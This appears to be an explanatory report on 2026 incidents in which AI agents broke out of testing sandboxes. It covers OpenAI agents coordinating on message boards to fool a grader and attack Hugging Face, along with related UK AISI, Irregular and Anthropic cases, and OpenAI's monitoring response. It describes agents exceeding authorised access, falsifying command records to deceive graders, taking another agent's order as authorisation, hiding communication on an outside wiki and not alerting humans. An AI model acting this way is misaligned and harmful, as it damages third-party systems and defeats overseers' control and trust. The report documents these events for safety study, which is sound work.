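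METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To find out why, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
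|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives can be hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for old records because they contain answers or because they show how the grader works. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. A model's chain of thought may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

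### A new goal or a longer route to the old one?

Most of this seems to have been an indirect attempt to get a passing score. One agent, which coordinated much of the work on fooling the grader, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards. Another agent suggested that agents about to submit their answers arrange for information about the grader to reach the board. As its own submission approached, it decided that this was too risky for its task and removed what it had set up.

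Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the result. One with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." Many of the volunteers believed that they had already lost, because they had seen their flag by cheating and expected the grader to notice. They therefore had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they volunteered, since doing so wouldn't have helped an agent that cared only about its own score.

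Omohundro's argument about AI drives fits only part of the agents' behavior. As he predicted, they acquired access and information that could be useful for almost any purpose, sometimes without a clear plan for using it. But he also expected advanced systems to protect themselves, and these agents sometimes volunteered to be the one that crashed. An agent seeking a passing score has a reason to keep running only while it thinks it can still pass.

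The agents also seem to have picked up goals from each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Training in teamwork may have taught the models to accept assignments from other agents without checking whether those agents had the authority to give them.

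An emergent goal has to be consistent, and the agents' aim of helping the group was only partly so. Some agents pursued it for long stretches and somewhat to their own disadvantage, so they were doing more than taking a longer route to their own score. But other agents on the board kept giving them work, and most had come there because they were stuck. Nobody has shown that they would have helped the group if their own tasks had been solvable, or that they would have kept pursuing this aim without the board. Researchers could test this by giving agents solvable tasks and letting them discover a similar board.

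Most agents recognized that the attack wasn't part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. The agent that had found the Hugging Face access keys vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

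The agents also developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contain such falsified results. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader. Attempts to deceive people were much rarer, though one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

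### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's investigation shows what the agents did and wrote, but little about why. OpenAI limited its scope to 26 June to 13 July, so it didn't cover the first message boards in May or the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. Almost all the records came from 7 July onwards. The investigators couldn't test how the research model would behave under other conditions, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the investigation's scope, and the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone.

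The team spent six days at OpenAI, too little time to read records that were often millions of tokens long. It therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the team. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that mattered to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

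### Incidents in other tests

Other incidents that summer involved different kinds of boundary. OpenAI's (2026) statement of 4 August describes two sets of tests by outside organisations.

UK AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. They were allowed to attack only a simulated network. Their instructions named that network and listed some systems as off limits, but didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another developer. In one of Sol's events, it reused an access key that the other developer's agent had left in public. In the other, it tried to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work. UK AISI considers the missing instructions about internet use a possible cause.

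The security company Irregular ran tests that were supposed to be offline, and told the models so, but a configuration error left the internet accessible. The invented name of one target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. If so, the model was doing what its testers had asked, and the error was that it could reach the internet.

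Anthropic had similar problems in tests with Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into three organisations' systems. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

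In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of records that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5's actions, which the article calls reckless. An accidental internet connection explains how a model reached a real system, but not why one model's behaviour was more concerning than another's.

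### Faulty isolation or a trained disposition?

Faulty isolation is a good explanation of how far OpenAI's agents got. Artifactory had flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer knew about. Agents that were meant to be separate shared a service, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In a properly sealed sandbox, the agents might have tried just as hard, but they wouldn't have reached Hugging Face.

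Sealing the agents in would not have changed what they were trying to do, though. They used message boards in several places, so the behaviour is hard to blame on a flaw in one of them. When OpenAI erased the first board, agents built another by a different method. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents had also used a website outside OpenAI as a message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

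The research model accounted for 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Whether this suggests that its training made it more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents had used the research model, agents using either model would have been equally likely to get involved.

The results with a public product's setup suggest that the model does have a disposition to break out, but that it depends on the conditions. The model was willing to break out when it had sparse instructions, was stuck and had plenty of time, and much less willing under other instructions. Both explanations are needed for the July attack, because the agents had to be willing to look for a way out and a way out had to exist.

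In response, OpenAI has added further layers of isolation and now monitors the chains of thought of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it improved those monitors knowing what had happened. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

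### The September escape

The new isolation failed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task in a sandbox without internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent found it could use a basic network service to send questions to a public chatbot. This was much less harmful than the July attack, but it was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since announcing its security improvements on 18 August.

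OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. It again paused training of its most advanced models, as it had for two weeks after the July attack. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks on the system.

By then, OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. All had happened by 20 July, according to Kahn. The research company Transluce said it had found signs of another OpenAI agent trying to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn's article appeared.
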